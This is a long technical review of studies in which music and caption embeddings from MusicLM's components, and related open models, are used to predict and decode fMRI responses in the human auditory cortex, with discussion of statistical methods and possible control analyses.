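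Similar evidence exists for speech. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* reports that deeper layers of speech networks correlate better with activity in higher-order auditory cortex.

The earlier study most like the MusicLM one is *Brains on Beats* (Güçlü, Thielen and colleagues, 2016), which used only music. It trained a network to predict tags such as "violin" or "no singer" and compared the network's eight layers with the brain activity of 12 people who had heard 25 six-second clips. The comparison used representational similarity analysis, which involves no regression, although Denk and colleagues describe the work as using encoding models. For each of the 300 possible pairs of clips, Güçlü and colleagues measured how different the two clips were in a given layer and how different the brain responses to them were in a small group of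 voxels. A layer matches a group of voxels if the pairs that differ most in one also differ most in the other.

Güçlü and colleagues found that shallow layers matched the front of the superior temporal gyrus best and deep layers matched the back. The superior temporal gyrus is a long ridge on the side of the brain that contains much of the auditory cortex. This result only partly agrees with the later studies. In all of them, shallow or intermediate layers fit best around Heschl's gyrus, the fold that holds the primary auditory cortex. But Tuckute and colleagues found that deeper stages also did better in front of Heschl's gyrus, where Güçlü and colleagues found a match with shallow layers. The music study by Güçlü and colleagues is the weaker evidence on this point, because it used so few clips and its matches became poorer toward the back.

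### Does averaging explain the disagreement?

Denk and colleagues warn that averaging w2v-BERT's activations confounds their comparison. Averaging discards the order of the activations, which MusicLM's own w2v-BERT tokens keep, and so loses much of what distinguishes a rising melody from a falling one. It largely preserves information about instruments, loudness and the presence of a singer, which MuLan probably captures too. Averaging may therefore have made w2v-BERT's fairly detailed embedding resemble MuLan's and hidden a difference that the full activations would have shown.

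This concern about w2v-BERT is reasonable, but averaging alone doesn't erase a gradient. Kell and colleagues and Tuckute and colleagues averaged every layer over their two-second sounds and still found a gradient. Güçlü and colleagues averaged their first five layers over six seconds, longer than the w2v-BERT window, but did not average the last three. Some of their gradient could therefore come from that difference in averaging rather than from depth.

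The choice of embeddings may matter more. w2v-BERT-avg is "low-level" only in comparison with MuLan. It comes from the seventh layer of a large network, and Agostinelli and colleagues, who built MusicLM, call that network's tokens "semantic" and SoundStream's "acoustic". Comparing MuLan with SoundStream would have tested the hierarchy better, but Denk and colleagues did not use SoundStream to predict voxels. MuLan and w2v-BERT also differ in training data, window length and number of dimensions, any of which could affect which parts of the brain each predicts well. Kell and colleagues avoided most of these problems by comparing layers of one network.

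The method of comparison also matters. In the study by Kell and colleagues, nearly all layers predicted the auditory cortex better than the sound-filter model did. The gradient came from slight differences in which of several good layers predicted each place best. If they had plotted two of their layers the way Denk and colleagues plotted MuLan and w2v-BERT-avg, they would probably have found a large overlap too, so overlapping maps are compatible with a gradient.

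Music might also reveal the hierarchy less clearly than a mixture of sounds. Kell and colleagues found that intermediate and deep layers predicted music-selective voxels about equally well, while deep layers best predicted speech-selective voxels. The GTZAN recordings contain only music, so they lack the contrast between sounds such as a spoken sentence and a passing car, which helps separate the layers in the other datasets. Güçlü and colleagues did find a gradient with music alone, but with different methods and far fewer clips.

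The evidence favors some hierarchy in the auditory cortex. It comes from many networks and two groups of listeners, and the effect disappears when researchers shuffle the networks' weights. The two embeddings in the MusicLM study, as prepared there, do not reveal this hierarchy. Tuckute and colleagues caution that a match between network stages and brain regions describes what sounds the regions respond to, but does not prove that the brain processes sound in the same sequence.

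Both embeddings contain information that distinguishes clips in some of the ways the auditory cortex does. But the overlap does not show that they are equally abstract, or that one could replace the other inside MusicLM.

### Predicting the embeddings from the brain

Denk and colleagues also ran the regression in reverse, predicting each embedding from brain activity. They divided the cortex into 150 anatomical regions, fitted a separate regression for each, and averaged the predictions of the six regions that did best in cross-validation. Most of the six were in the auditory cortex.

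Their main score is identification accuracy. Let *C*ᵢⱼ be the correlation between the embedding predicted for clip *i* and the true embedding of clip *j*. For each clip, they counted how often the right answer beat a wrong one:

$$\text{accuracy}_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\,[\,C_{ii}>C_{ij}\,]$$

The bold 1 equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise, and *n* is the number of clips. The researchers then averaged over all clips. Guessing would give 0.5.

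| Embedding | Identification accuracy | Average rank of the right clip out of 60 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuLan, music tower | 0.876 | 8 | 0.307 |
| w2v-BERT-avg | 0.837 | 11 | 0.113 |
| MuLan, text tower | 0.817 | 12 | 0.181 |
| SoundStream-avg | 0.674 | 20 | 0.184 |

MuLan's music embedding ranks first in both accuracy and correlation. Its accuracy is 0.039 higher than that of w2v-BERT-avg, a gap larger than the standard deviation between listeners for either embedding (0.015 for MuLan and 0.005 for w2v-BERT-avg). w2v-BERT-avg ranks second in accuracy and SoundStream-avg ranks last, but they swap places in correlation, where SoundStream-avg is just ahead of MuLan's text embedding.

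The number of dimensions probably explains much of this. Identification combines evidence from all the numbers in an embedding, so weak information about each of 1,024 numbers can add up to a good guess. If the numbers varied independently, the correlation between a predicted embedding and a wrong clip's embedding would typically be about 1/√*d* from zero, where *d* is the number of dimensions. That is 0.088 for SoundStream-avg, which has 128 dimensions, and 0.031 for w2v-BERT-avg, which has 1,024. A correlation of 0.113 with the right w2v-BERT-avg embedding would then be 3.6 times the typical chance value, while 0.184 for SoundStream-avg would be only 2.1 times. The dimensions of real embeddings overlap, which reduces the advantage of size but doesn't eliminate it.

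A raw correlation is therefore a poor way to rank embeddings of different sizes. Denk and colleagues say that its magnitude depends strongly on how expressive the embedding is. Yet they recommend using the correlations to rank the embeddings, which is hard to reconcile with the different orders in the two columns. Identification accuracy better suits their goal of recognizing the music a person had heard, but it favors large embeddings. MuLan's music tower still leads on this measure, with an eighth as many numbers as w2v-BERT-avg.

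MuLan's lead doesn't show that the auditory cortex represents music at MuLan's level of abstraction. Poor alignment with the scans may have lowered the scores of w2v-BERT and SoundStream, and MuLan's ten-second window averages more scans than a shorter one would, which reduces noise. The results also aren't evidence for or against the hierarchy. The selected regions include both Heschl's gyrus and areas around it, so the scores measure how much of each embedding the researchers could recover from the best regions together, not whether different embeddings are best recovered from different regions.

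Tempo seems to get lost in the reconstructions. Denk and colleagues estimated the beats per minute of each original clip and of the music MusicLM generated from the brain-predicted MuLan embedding. The two tempos came within 5% of each other no more often than the tempos of an original and a randomly chosen reconstruction. MuLan embeddings may still encode tempo, because the scans may be too slow to capture it or the beat-estimation software may have made too many mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge.

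### What the regression weights add

A map of prediction scores shows how well an embedding predicts each voxel, but not which properties of the music the prediction depends on. Two voxels could both score 0.6 even if one responds more to classical music and the other more to hip-hop. Their regression weights would differ, because the weights determine which embeddings produce a high predicted response.

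Denk and colleagues therefore took the 600 voxels that MuLan predicted best in each listener, about 1% of the total and almost all in the auditory cortex. Each voxel has 128 weights, so the five listeners together give a table of 3,000 rows and 128 columns. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the rows differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on.

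Each direction, or component, has 128 numbers, so it can describe voxels and music on the same axis. Write **b** for a voxel's weights, **b̄** for the average weights of all 3,000 voxels, **m** for the MuLan embedding of a clip, and **u**ₖ for the *k*-th component. The predicted response splits into

$$\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{b}=\mathbf{m}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{b}}+\sum_k \big[(\mathbf{b}-\bar{\mathbf{b}})\cdot\mathbf{u}_k\big]\big[\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{u}_k\big].$$

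The first term is an average voxel's response. In the sum, the first bracket is the voxel's position on a component and the second is the clip's position. When both are large and positive, the component raises the predicted response. If hip-hop clips lie at the positive end of a component and classical clips at the negative end, a voxel with a positive position should respond more to hip-hop than an average voxel does.

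The first three components account for 25.8%, 11.0% and 5.4% of the variance in the weights, or 42.2% together. The first component dominates in cortex near the middle of the head, and the second or third dominates farther out. This pattern appears in all five listeners, although the exact locations of the second and third components vary. On the same axes, hip-hop and classical clips fall at opposite ends, but many other genres overlap.

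The auditory cortex is less uniform than it appears in the maps of scores. Denk and colleagues point out that the comparison between MuLan and w2v-BERT-avg does not show this gradient. The primary auditory cortex lies toward the inner end, so the direction partly fits the outward gradient that Kell and colleagues found. But PCA ranks components by how much variance they explain, not by how abstract they are, so the shift could reflect a simple property of the sound, such as its bass energy.

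*BAN* (2025) also found regional differences by applying PCA to the weights of a different model, fitted to brain responses to ten musical genres. The genres were more distinct in Heschl's sulcus (a groove next to Heschl's gyrus) and on the outer part of the superior temporal gyrus than in Heschl's gyrus. One listener was an exception, with genre-specific responses over a much larger area.

The components need careful interpretation because ridge regression's penalty shrinks the weights most along directions in which the embeddings vary little. The remaining weights therefore tend to lie along MuLan's main directions of variation. If MuLan already places hip-hop far from classical music, the first component may separate them partly for that reason. Comparing the components with a PCA of the MuLan embeddings would help distinguish the brain's contribution from MuLan's, but Denk and colleagues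 do not describe such a comparison.

In one useful check, they compared the distances between genres on the component axes with the mistakes their decoding models made. The decoder tended to confuse genres that lay close together, such as jazz with classical music or blues, and disco with hip-hop. This suggests that the components reflect real differences in brain activity, since the decoder had to tell the genres apart from scans alone. However, the two analyses are not entirely independent, because both rely on MuLan and the same recordings.

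### An open model on the same recordings

MuLan and MusicLM are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot compute new MuLan embeddings or examine its layers. *R&B* (Ferrante, Ciferri and Toschi, 2024) repeated part of the work on the same recordings with CLAP, an open network. Like MuLan, CLAP has an audio part and a text part trained together contrastively. It was trained on audio in general, not only music, and its embeddings have 512 numbers.

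Ferrante and colleagues allowed for the delay in the blood response as *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* did, with one averaged brain reading per clip. They fitted an encoding model for each voxel and kept the 833 voxels with a cross-validated correlation above 0.1. These lay mostly in the temporal lobe, including the primary auditory cortex and the superior temporal gyrus. A network that anyone can download therefore predicts activity in broadly the same part of the brain as MuLan does.

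For decoding, they pooled the five listeners' data instead of fitting a separate model for each listener. They tried three ways of making the brains comparable. Anatomical alignment fits every brain to a standard template. Hyperalignment rotates the listeners' response patterns so that responses to the same music match as closely as possible. Linear alignment uses ridge regression to map the listeners' responses into a common space.

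| Embedding and method | Identification accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLAP, pooled, linear alignment | 0.901 |
| CLAP, pooled, hyperalignment | 0.881 |
| MuLan music, separate listeners | 0.876 |
| CLAP, pooled, anatomical alignment | 0.775 |

Ferrante and colleagues correctly present the 0.901 as an advance over the MuLan result in identifying music from scans, but it doesn't show that CLAP resembles the brain more than MuLan does. Changing only the alignment method changes CLAP's accuracy by 0.126, about five times its best lead over MuLan. The studies also differ in how they handled the delay in the blood response, how many scans they averaged and how they chose voxels. A fair comparison would put both embeddings through the same procedure, which only someone with access to MuLan can do.

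Ferrante and colleagues also decoded from one scan at a time, and accuracy tended to rise through the clip, peaking near the end. They suggest that longer listening gives the brain more information. Leftover responses to the previous clip may also lower accuracy early on. In the MusicLM comparison, all four MuLan windows extend at least ten seconds into the clip, while the earliest w2v-BERT window ends after five. w2v-BERT-avg may therefore have lost some accuracy because more of its windows fell on less informative scans.

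Ferrante and colleagues used only CLAP's final output, so their results cannot show whether shallow and deep embeddings predict activity in different parts of the auditory cortex. Both the network and the recordings are public, so researchers could extract CLAP's earlier layers, use the same window and delay for each, and map where each layer predicts activity better than the final one.

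## Audio embeddings against text embeddings

MusicLM can follow a text prompt only to the extent that MuLan's text and music towers give similar embeddings to a description and the music it describes. Denk and colleagues compared the towers by predicting each brain voxel's response to a clip from the clip's music embedding and, separately, from the text embedding of its caption.

The text tower receives only the caption, not the sound, so two clips with the same caption have the same text embedding, however different they sound. When text embeddings predict how a voxel's response differs between clips, the captions must therefore contain something that correlates with that difference. Researchers can start looking for it by reading the captions, a starting point that audio embeddings don't provide.

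The text tower adds general knowledge about music from its training. The embedding of a caption that mentions only a distorted guitar may also reflect what usually accompanies one, such as loud drums. But the embedding contains no information about the particular clip beyond what is in the caption.

### Captions from people outside the scanner

The recordings had no descriptions, so Denk and colleagues hired musicians, music teachers and composers through a freelance website to write them. The researchers asked for about four sentences on each 15-second clip, including an explanation or impression of the piece. A sample caption described a drum and bass track suitable for a car racing game, with turntable scratching, sampled screams and a sinister synthesizer tune. The professionals wrote in Japanese, and the researchers translated the captions into English with DeepL, a machine translation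 service. The translated captions average about 46 words.

Most captions cover genre, instruments, rhythm and mood. In Denk and colleagues' examples, the caption for a classical clip describes several violins playing a simple melody almost in unison, and the caption for a metal clip describes technical guitar solos, distortion and heavy bass. Many captions also suggest a setting, such as a café for a reggae track. The captions add information beyond the genre labels, and one clip labeled hip-hop in GTZAN is captioned "a rap-rock piece".

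Text embeddings lose some information about the music and how listeners experience it. Two of the ten printed captions mention "guitar cutting", a literal rendering of a Japanese term for choppy rhythm strumming. MuLan's text tower may not have learned to interpret this phrase. The captions also come from people other than the five listeners, so they may miss details of a listener's own experience, as Denk and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a disco track has the same caption whether a listener loves it or finds it irritating. The text embedding also stays the same throughout a clip.

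These flaws in the captions should lower the text scores, so they cannot be the reason if captions still predict brain activity well. But they may be the reason if captions do worse than audio, in which case the difference would not be evidence about how the brain processes sound.

### What overlapping maps leave open

Text and music embeddings both predicted activity in the auditory cortex, largely in the same voxels. Denk and colleagues report that in some listeners, the inner side of the superior temporal sulcus, a groove below the superior temporal gyrus, represented music more strongly than the outer side. They describe the overall difference as modest. Decoding worked for both but was less accurate for text.

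As with MuLan and w2v-BERT-avg, the overlap does not show that the two embeddings contain the same information. Take an imaginary voxel in which the music embedding explains 0.20 of the variance and the text embedding explains 0.12. It appears on both maps. A joint model of both embeddings could explain anything from 0.20 to 0.32, leaving aside unusual cases in which features help only in combination:

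| Variance explained by both together | Audio adds | Text adds | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

What an embedding adds is its unique contribution, the part of the joint score that disappears when the researcher removes that embedding. In the middle row, the joint model explains 0.21. Without audio, 0.12 remains, so audio adds 0.09. Without text, 0.20 remains, so text adds 0.01. The other 0.11 is shared, meaning that either embedding can explain it alone. In symbols, with *A* for audio and *T* for text,

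$$\text{unique}_A=R^2_{AT}-R^2_T,\qquad \text{unique}_T=R^2_{AT}-R^2_A,\qquad \text{shared}=R^2_A+R^2_T-R^2_{AT}.$$

In the top row, the captions add nothing useful to the audio embedding. In the bottom row, the two embeddings predict entirely different parts of the voxel's response. The separate maps would look the same in every case, so the joint model is needed to distinguish them.

Overlap can also hide differences between brain areas. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) points out that the same features may predict two areas well and still affect them differently. For example, captions might predict one voxel because of words about singing and its neighbor because of words about drums. The study proposes measuring how similarly two areas respond to the stimulus properties that the features capture, which a map of prediction scores does not show.

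### Fitting both embeddings at once

The 2023 preprint contained only the separate maps. For the 2025 paper, Denk and colleagues added a joint model, which they fitted with banded ridge regression.

Ordinary ridge regression would apply one penalty to all 256 numbers, 128 from each tower. But the best penalty depends partly on how well a set of features predicts the voxel. If the music embedding predicts it well and the text embedding poorly, a penalty that suits the music may be too weak for the text, and the model will fit noise through the captions. A stronger penalty would prevent this but would also hold back the music. Banded ridge regression gives each set its own penalty. It minimizes

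$$\lVert X_Ab_A+X_Tb_T-y\rVert^2+\alpha_A\lVert b_A\rVert^2+\alpha_T\lVert b_T\rVert^2,$$

where *X*_A and *X*_T are the tables of music and text embeddings, *b*_A and *b*_T are their weights, and *y* is the voxel's readings. Cross-validation chooses α_A and α_T. If the captions do not help to predict a voxel, a very large α_T shrinks their weights almost to zero, and what remains is in effect a music-only model. The same thing can happen if the captions do help but only repeat what the music embedding already provides.

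The size of the weights is therefore a poor guide to what each embedding contains. Dupré la Tour and colleagues, in their paper on the method, note that with two identical sets of features, minor details of the fitting can determine whether the model uses one, the other or both. The unique contributions don't have this problem, because if the two embeddings were identical, removing either one would not make the predictions worse, and the calculation would correctly count everything they predict as shared.

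A joint model can also do worse than one of its parts. *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* (Lin, Naselaris and colleagues, 2023) combined seven layers of an image-recognition network to predict people's brain responses to photographs. With a single penalty, the joint model often predicted a voxel less accurately than the best layer alone, probably because so many features are hard to fit with limited data. The subtraction then gives a negative unique contribution, which makes no sense as a share of variance.

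Lin and colleagues instead used stacking, which fits a separate regression for each layer and then averages the predictions using nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In the 2,000 voxels they examined most closely, stacking always beat the best single layer. Banded ridge regression also reduces overfitting but cannot rule it out. In the imaginary voxel, if the joint model lost 0.01 of explained variance to overfitting, the text embedding's contribution would fall to zero. With 480 training clips and 60 test clips, a unique contribution near zero is weak evidence that the captions add nothing.

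### Subtracting correlations changes the shares

Denk and colleagues calculated unique contributions by subtracting correlations, although they describe the result as explained variance. The two are on different scales. If a model's predictions have the right size, the explained variance is the square of the correlation, so the imaginary voxel gives these numbers:

| | Explained variance | Correlation |
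|---|---|---|
| Audio alone | 0.20 | 0.447 |
| Text alone | 0.12 | 0.346 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.458 |
| Audio adds | 0.09 | 0.112 |
| Text adds | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Counted as shared | 0.11 | 0.335 |

The shared part makes up 52% of the joint score when measured by explained variance, but 73% when measured by correlation. The error from using correlation is clearest when the embeddings share nothing. If they explain 0.20 and 0.12 of the variance separately and 0.32 together, the correlations are 0.447, 0.346 and 0.566. Subtracting the joint correlation from the sum of the separate ones then gives a shared part of 0.228, although the true value is zero. Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore use *R*², which they can divide among sets of features, instead of correlation.

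The choice between correlation and explained variance also affects comparisons between voxels. Suppose text adds 0.01 of explained variance in each of two voxels. In the first, audio alone explains 0.04, so adding text raises the correlation from 0.200 to 0.224. In the second, audio alone explains 0.49, and adding text raises the correlation from 0.700 to 0.707. The same contribution looks about three times as large in the first voxel. A map of correlation differences would therefore understate what text adds in the middle of the auditory cortex, where the music embedding predicts best.

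The finding that text adds less than music holds whether the loss is measured in correlation or squared correlation, although the size of the difference changes. In a given voxel, if removing the music embedding lowers the correlation more than removing the text embedding does, it also lowers the squared correlation more, as long as the correlations are positive.

### Why captions predict the auditory cortex

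Denk and colleagues found that the text embedding makes a smaller unique contribution than the music embedding. They conclude that most of the information the text model uses for its predictions is also in the music embedding. They give no figures for either contribution in the main text. One would expect the text embedding to contribute less, since the music tower receives the recording and the text tower receives only someone's summary of it.

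It is harder to explain why a summary in words predicts activity in the auditory cortex at all. This part of the brain may represent what music means to people, for example that a song is sad or suits a dance floor. Denk and colleagues lean toward this view, interpreting their results as showing that "high-level musical semantics" are centered on the auditory cortex but not confined to it. They acknowledge that this may seem at odds with theories in which the brain handles meaning in widely distributed regions that respond in the same way to sounds, words and pictures. The location of the well-predicted voxels is a problem for a strong version of their view. If captions predicted brain activity because of meaning in this general sense, they should also do well in many regions outside the auditory cortex, but Denk and colleagues found only a modest number of significant voxels there.

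A simpler answer is that the words in a caption correlate with particular sounds. Music with "distorted guitars" tends to have a lot of high-frequency energy, and music described as "several violins" usually has no drums. Captions could therefore predict activity in a voxel that responds only to drumbeats and represents nothing about meaning. Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe a similar case in vision. In an earlier study, labels for the objects and actions in a scene predicted activity in low-level visual areas because those labels tend to occur with certain kinds of movement. When the researchers added a measure of movement and fitted both sets of features with banded ridge regression, the model did not use the labels in those areas.

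This explanation fits the small unique contribution of text, since a description of sounds should add little to an embedding of the sounds themselves. But the first explanation fits too, because the music tower learned from text and may capture the same meanings as the captions. We cannot tell from the joint model whether the shared information concerns sound or meaning. Anatomy does not settle the question either, because according to *Deep Sound Synthesis Matched to Brain Activity Recapitulates Preferential Responses*, it is poorly understood how the auditory system turns acoustic signals into categories such as speech and music.

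A third possibility is that the overlap comes more from MuLan's training than from the brain. If contrastive training had worked perfectly, every caption would have the same embedding as its clip. The two brain maps would then be identical except for the changes between windows, whatever the auditory cortex represented. Denk and colleagues note that training cannot achieve this, because many texts fit one clip and many clips fit one text. But to the extent that training succeeded, it made the maps overlap and kept each embedding's unique contribution small. Lin and colleagues warn of a similar effect with layers of one network, which share so much information that each seems to add little.

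Denk and colleagues are probably right to infer from the overlap that the towers learned similar representations, but the brain data support a narrower claim, that the towers share some of the information that distinguishes clips in the auditory cortex. Someone with access to MuLan could test the similarity more directly, without brain scans, by comparing the embeddings of the 540 clips with those of their captions.

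Because the towers' embeddings share a format, a researcher could fit the weights for a voxel on music embeddings and then, without refitting, use them to predict the voxel's activity from text embeddings. Good predictions would show that the towers express the relevant information in the same directions of the 128-dimensional space. MusicLM relies on this when a text embedding replaces a music embedding. Separate regressions do not test it, because each can learn its own weights.

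### Captions and the visual cortex

In vision, language has seemed to matter more. Denk and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Wang, Kay and colleagues that training image networks with natural language on a large and diverse dataset gives better models of the high-level visual cortex. The best-known such network, CLIP, has an image tower and a text tower and resembles MuLan. But CLIP usually receives the image itself in these comparisons, so its success shows at most that language helped it learn useful visual features.

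Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, used only text embeddings. Eight people had looked at thousands of photographs in a brain scanner, and five other people had written a caption for each photograph. The researchers embedded each caption with MPNet, a language model that had never received an image, and averaged the five embeddings for each photograph. Linear regressions on these averages predicted activity across large parts of the visual system. For new sentences about people, the regressions predicted high activity in areas known to respond to faces and bodies, and for new sentences about landscapes, they predicted high activity in areas known to respond to places.

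Doerig and colleagues then tested which parts of the captions mattered. In a representational similarity analysis, embeddings of full captions matched activity in high-level visual areas better than embeddings of lists of the objects in the photograph, the nouns alone, or the verbs alone, and better than an average of separately embedded words. Word order hardly mattered, because MPNet gave scrambled captions nearly the same embeddings as the originals, with a correlation of 0.91. The advantage of full captions therefore comes from the combination of words, not grammar. The MusicLM study has no comparable tests, so its captions might predict brain activity entirely because of a few words such as "drums" and "vocals".

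McMahon, Conwell and colleagues (2024), in *Language model prediction of visual cortex responses to dynamic social scenes*, report that the match between caption embeddings and the high-level visual cortex depends strongly on nouns. They suggest that language models do well because they represent the people and objects in the image. The two results are compatible, since nouns can account for most of the match while the other words improve it. But this paper's greater emphasis on nouns favors the simpler explanation that caption embeddings match the cortex because captions list what is in the image.

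An experiment with monkeys supports this too. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, reasoned that if captions predict the visual cortex because language has shaped human vision, they should not predict it in an animal without language. They compared fMRI data from four people with electrode recordings from six macaques that had looked at the same 1,000 photographs. The average prediction scores were:

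| Brain area | Image-only networks | Text-only networks | Networks trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Macaque, high-level visual cortex | 0.441 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Human, early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| Macaque, early visual cortex (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 | 0.348 |

Captions predicted activity in the high-level visual cortex of macaques about as well as in that of humans. Conwell and colleagues conclude that this is probably because language and vision both reflect the structure of the visual world. People mention dogs, plates and faces because scenes contain them, and a monkey's brain distinguishes many of the same things. Captions of sounds could likewise predict activity in the auditory cortex because people describe differences that any good auditory system would register.

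Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, argue, by contrast, that language does modulate human vision. They agree that comparing networks with brains provides limited evidence, because nobody fully understands what the networks contain, so they added evidence from people with brain lesions. Their conclusion and the monkey results can both be right, because language may influence vision even though the ability of captions to predict activity in the visual cortex is not good evidence that it does.

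In the table, captions predict early visual cortex far worse than images do. In the auditory cortex, text and music embeddings predict largely the same voxels, and the reported maps show no comparable divide between regions. This is probably because a caption restricts sound more than it restricts an image. "A man walking a dog" fits countless arrangements of edges and colors, and early visual cortex responds to where in the image these appear. "Distorted guitars and fast drums" fits a much narrower range of sounds, especially once Denk and colleagues have averaged the brain's response over ten seconds. This again supports the explanation that the words in the captions go with particular sounds.

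Timing may provide another way to separate sound from meaning. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain*, a study of electrical activity at the scalp, found that image networks best account for the brain's early responses to a picture, while language models capture later ones. Such recordings have millisecond resolution. The music scans were taken once every 1.5 seconds, which is too slow to separate an early response to a guitar's sound from a later recognition of the style.

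### Does text really add less in music than in vision?

Denk and colleagues write that the small unique contribution of text differs notably from findings in vision, where text features predict activity that image features do not. The results of Conwell and colleagues seem to agree. They divided the variance in human high-level visual cortex among three predictors, namely the best image-only network, the best text-only network and the macaque recordings:

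| Explained by | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| All three predictors | 46.6% |
| Image network only | 18.4% |
| Text network only | 14.6% |
| Text network and macaques | 12.1% |
| Image network and macaques | 8.3% |

The remaining combinations came to about zero. To compare only text and images, one can ignore whether the macaque recordings also explain a given part. Text then adds 26.7% (14.6% + 12.1%) beyond the image network, images add 26.7% (18.4% + 8.3%) beyond the text network, and the two networks share 46.6%. In the imaginary music voxel, text adds only about 5% of the joint score.

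But the contrast between hearing and seeing could result from the choice of audio embedding. Conwell and colleagues used an image network trained only on images, so text could add information that the network lacked. MuLan's music tower, however, learned from text. If captions contain information about mood that sound-only training would miss, the music tower may already have acquired it, and the text embedding would then appear to add nothing.

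A fairer comparison would combine the text embedding with an audio network that had never learned from text. Denk and colleagues used such a network, w2v-BERT, but they don't describe a joint model of w2v-BERT-avg and captions. If adding text improved predictions a lot for w2v-BERT-avg but only a little for MuLan's music embedding, that would suggest the music tower had learned something from text that helps predict brain activity. This comparison would be more informative for interpreting MuLan than the overlap between its two towers.

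### Tests that could separate the explanations

The main text of the 2025 paper does not report the most obvious control, an embedding of the same captions from a language model never trained on audio. MuLan's text tower started as BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text, so the original BERT would be a well-matched choice. The captions and brain recordings are public, so this test doesn't require access to MuLan. If BERT predicted the auditory cortex about as well as the text tower does, joint training could not be the main reason for the overlap.

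The control would need a carefully chosen language model, because even a text-only model can have learned which differences between descriptions matter for a task. The version of MPNet that Doerig and colleagues used had never received an image, but it had been trained to give similar embeddings to different captions of the same photograph, including captions from the collection they studied. The control would also need to treat embeddings of different sizes comparably, since MPNet's have 768 numbers, six times as many as MuLan's.

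Comparisons that use no neural network would avoid these problems. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, people judged how similar images were and how similar sentences describing them were. Both sets of judgments matched brain activity in much the same high-level visual regions, with peak correlations of 0.363 for images and 0.353 for sentences. Nobody had trained the two sets of judgments to agree. Researchers could do the same for music, with one group judging the clips and another judging the captions.

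None of this would separate meaning from sound, because "distorted guitar" goes with a particular sound whichever model processes the words. To separate them, researchers could add detailed sound features to the joint model and check whether text still improves its predictions. They could also make two versions of the captions, one with only the words about mood and setting and the other with only those about instruments and tempo. If the mood words alone predicted activity in the auditory cortex after the model had accounted for the sound features, there would be a much stronger case that meaning contributes to the predictions.

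The most direct test would put the captions in the scanner. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, used recordings of 17 people who had encountered 180 concepts in three forms, as a word in a sentence, a word in a cloud of related words, and a picture with a label. For each voxel, they listed the average response to every concept in each form and calculated

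$$C=\tfrac{1}{3}\big[r(S,P)+r(S,W)+r(W,P)\big],$$

where *S*, *P* and *W* are the lists for sentences, pictures and word clouds, and *r* is their correlation. A high *C* means that a voxel responds strongly to the same concepts whatever their form. Language models predicted activity better in voxels with a high *C*, even where the response to language itself was weak.

For music, the corresponding measure would be the correlation between a voxel's responses to hearing the clips and to reading their captions. The explanations lead to different expectations:

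| Test | The auditory cortex represents meaning | Caption words go with sounds | The towers' training created the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embed the captions with a text-only model | Predictions remain good | Predictions remain good | Predictions get much worse |
| Add detailed sound features | Text still adds something | Text adds almost nothing | No clear expectation |
| Scan people reading the captions | Responses resemble those to the music | Little resemblance | Little resemblance |

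A positive result in the last test would still need checking, since people may imagine the music as they read. The explanations could also all be partly right. Joint training could account for some of the overlap in MuLan's maps even if a text-only model also predicted the auditory cortex, and some voxels could respond to sound and others to meaning.

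## Controls: genre labels, sound features and other rival predictors

MuLan's music embedding might predict a voxel's activity only because it reflects something simpler, such as the clip's genre or the presence of a singer. To check, researchers fit the same regression to the simpler description and compare the two scores on new music. A higher score for the embedding is much stronger evidence that it captures something more if the rival description is detailed.

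### What a genre label can predict

Denk and colleagues chose genre labels as the rival. Each clip's one-hot vector has a 1 for its genre and nine zeros, so the regression has one weight per genre, and that weight is the whole prediction. For genre *g*, ridge regression gives

$$b_g=\frac{n}{n+\alpha}\,\bar y_g$$

where *ȳ*_g is the voxel's average reading for that genre in the training data, *n* is the number of training windows in the genre and α is the penalty. Each genre has 48 training clips, or 192 windows. Since *n* is the same for every genre, the penalty shrinks all ten predictions by the same factor, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The genre model can therefore predict each genre's average response and nothing else.

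Take an imaginary voxel that responds to metal more than to classical music, and to singing in both. Suppose the average readings in training were 2 for metal and −2 for classical music:

| Test clip | Measured | Predicted from genre | Predicted from an embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal with singing | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Metal without singing | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Classical with singing | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |
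| Classical without singing | −3 | −2 | −2.5 |

The genre model's correlation is 0.89, the highest possible here using genre alone, and the embedding's is 0.98. We can conclude from these two scores that the embedding contains more than genre, but not that the extra information concerns singing.

Denk and colleagues report that MuLan predicted activity in the auditory cortex "more broadly and with higher accuracy" than the genre vectors did. The main text gives no average scores for the two models and no significance test of the difference. The evidence is a map of one listener's brain that colors only voxels with a correlation above 0.4. Maps for the other four listeners are in the supplement.

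In the 2023 preprint, Denk and colleagues colored a voxel only if both models exceeded the 0.4 threshold, and almost all such voxels lay in the auditory cortex. A voxel where MuLan reached 0.6 and genre only 0.3 would therefore stay blank, even though it would be strong evidence for MuLan. Such a map can show whether one model is more accurate where both do well, but not whether it predicts more voxels well. The caption of the 2025 version no longer mentions both models, so the rule may have changed.

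The higher accuracy is still believable, and it shows that MuLan's embedding contributes more than the ten GTZAN labels. But those labels are crude. One clip labeled hip-hop is really rap-rock, and an embedding that placed it between hip-hop and rock could predict brain activity better than the label just by representing genre more finely. The gain could also come from information about instruments, voice, or changes in loudness or tempo.

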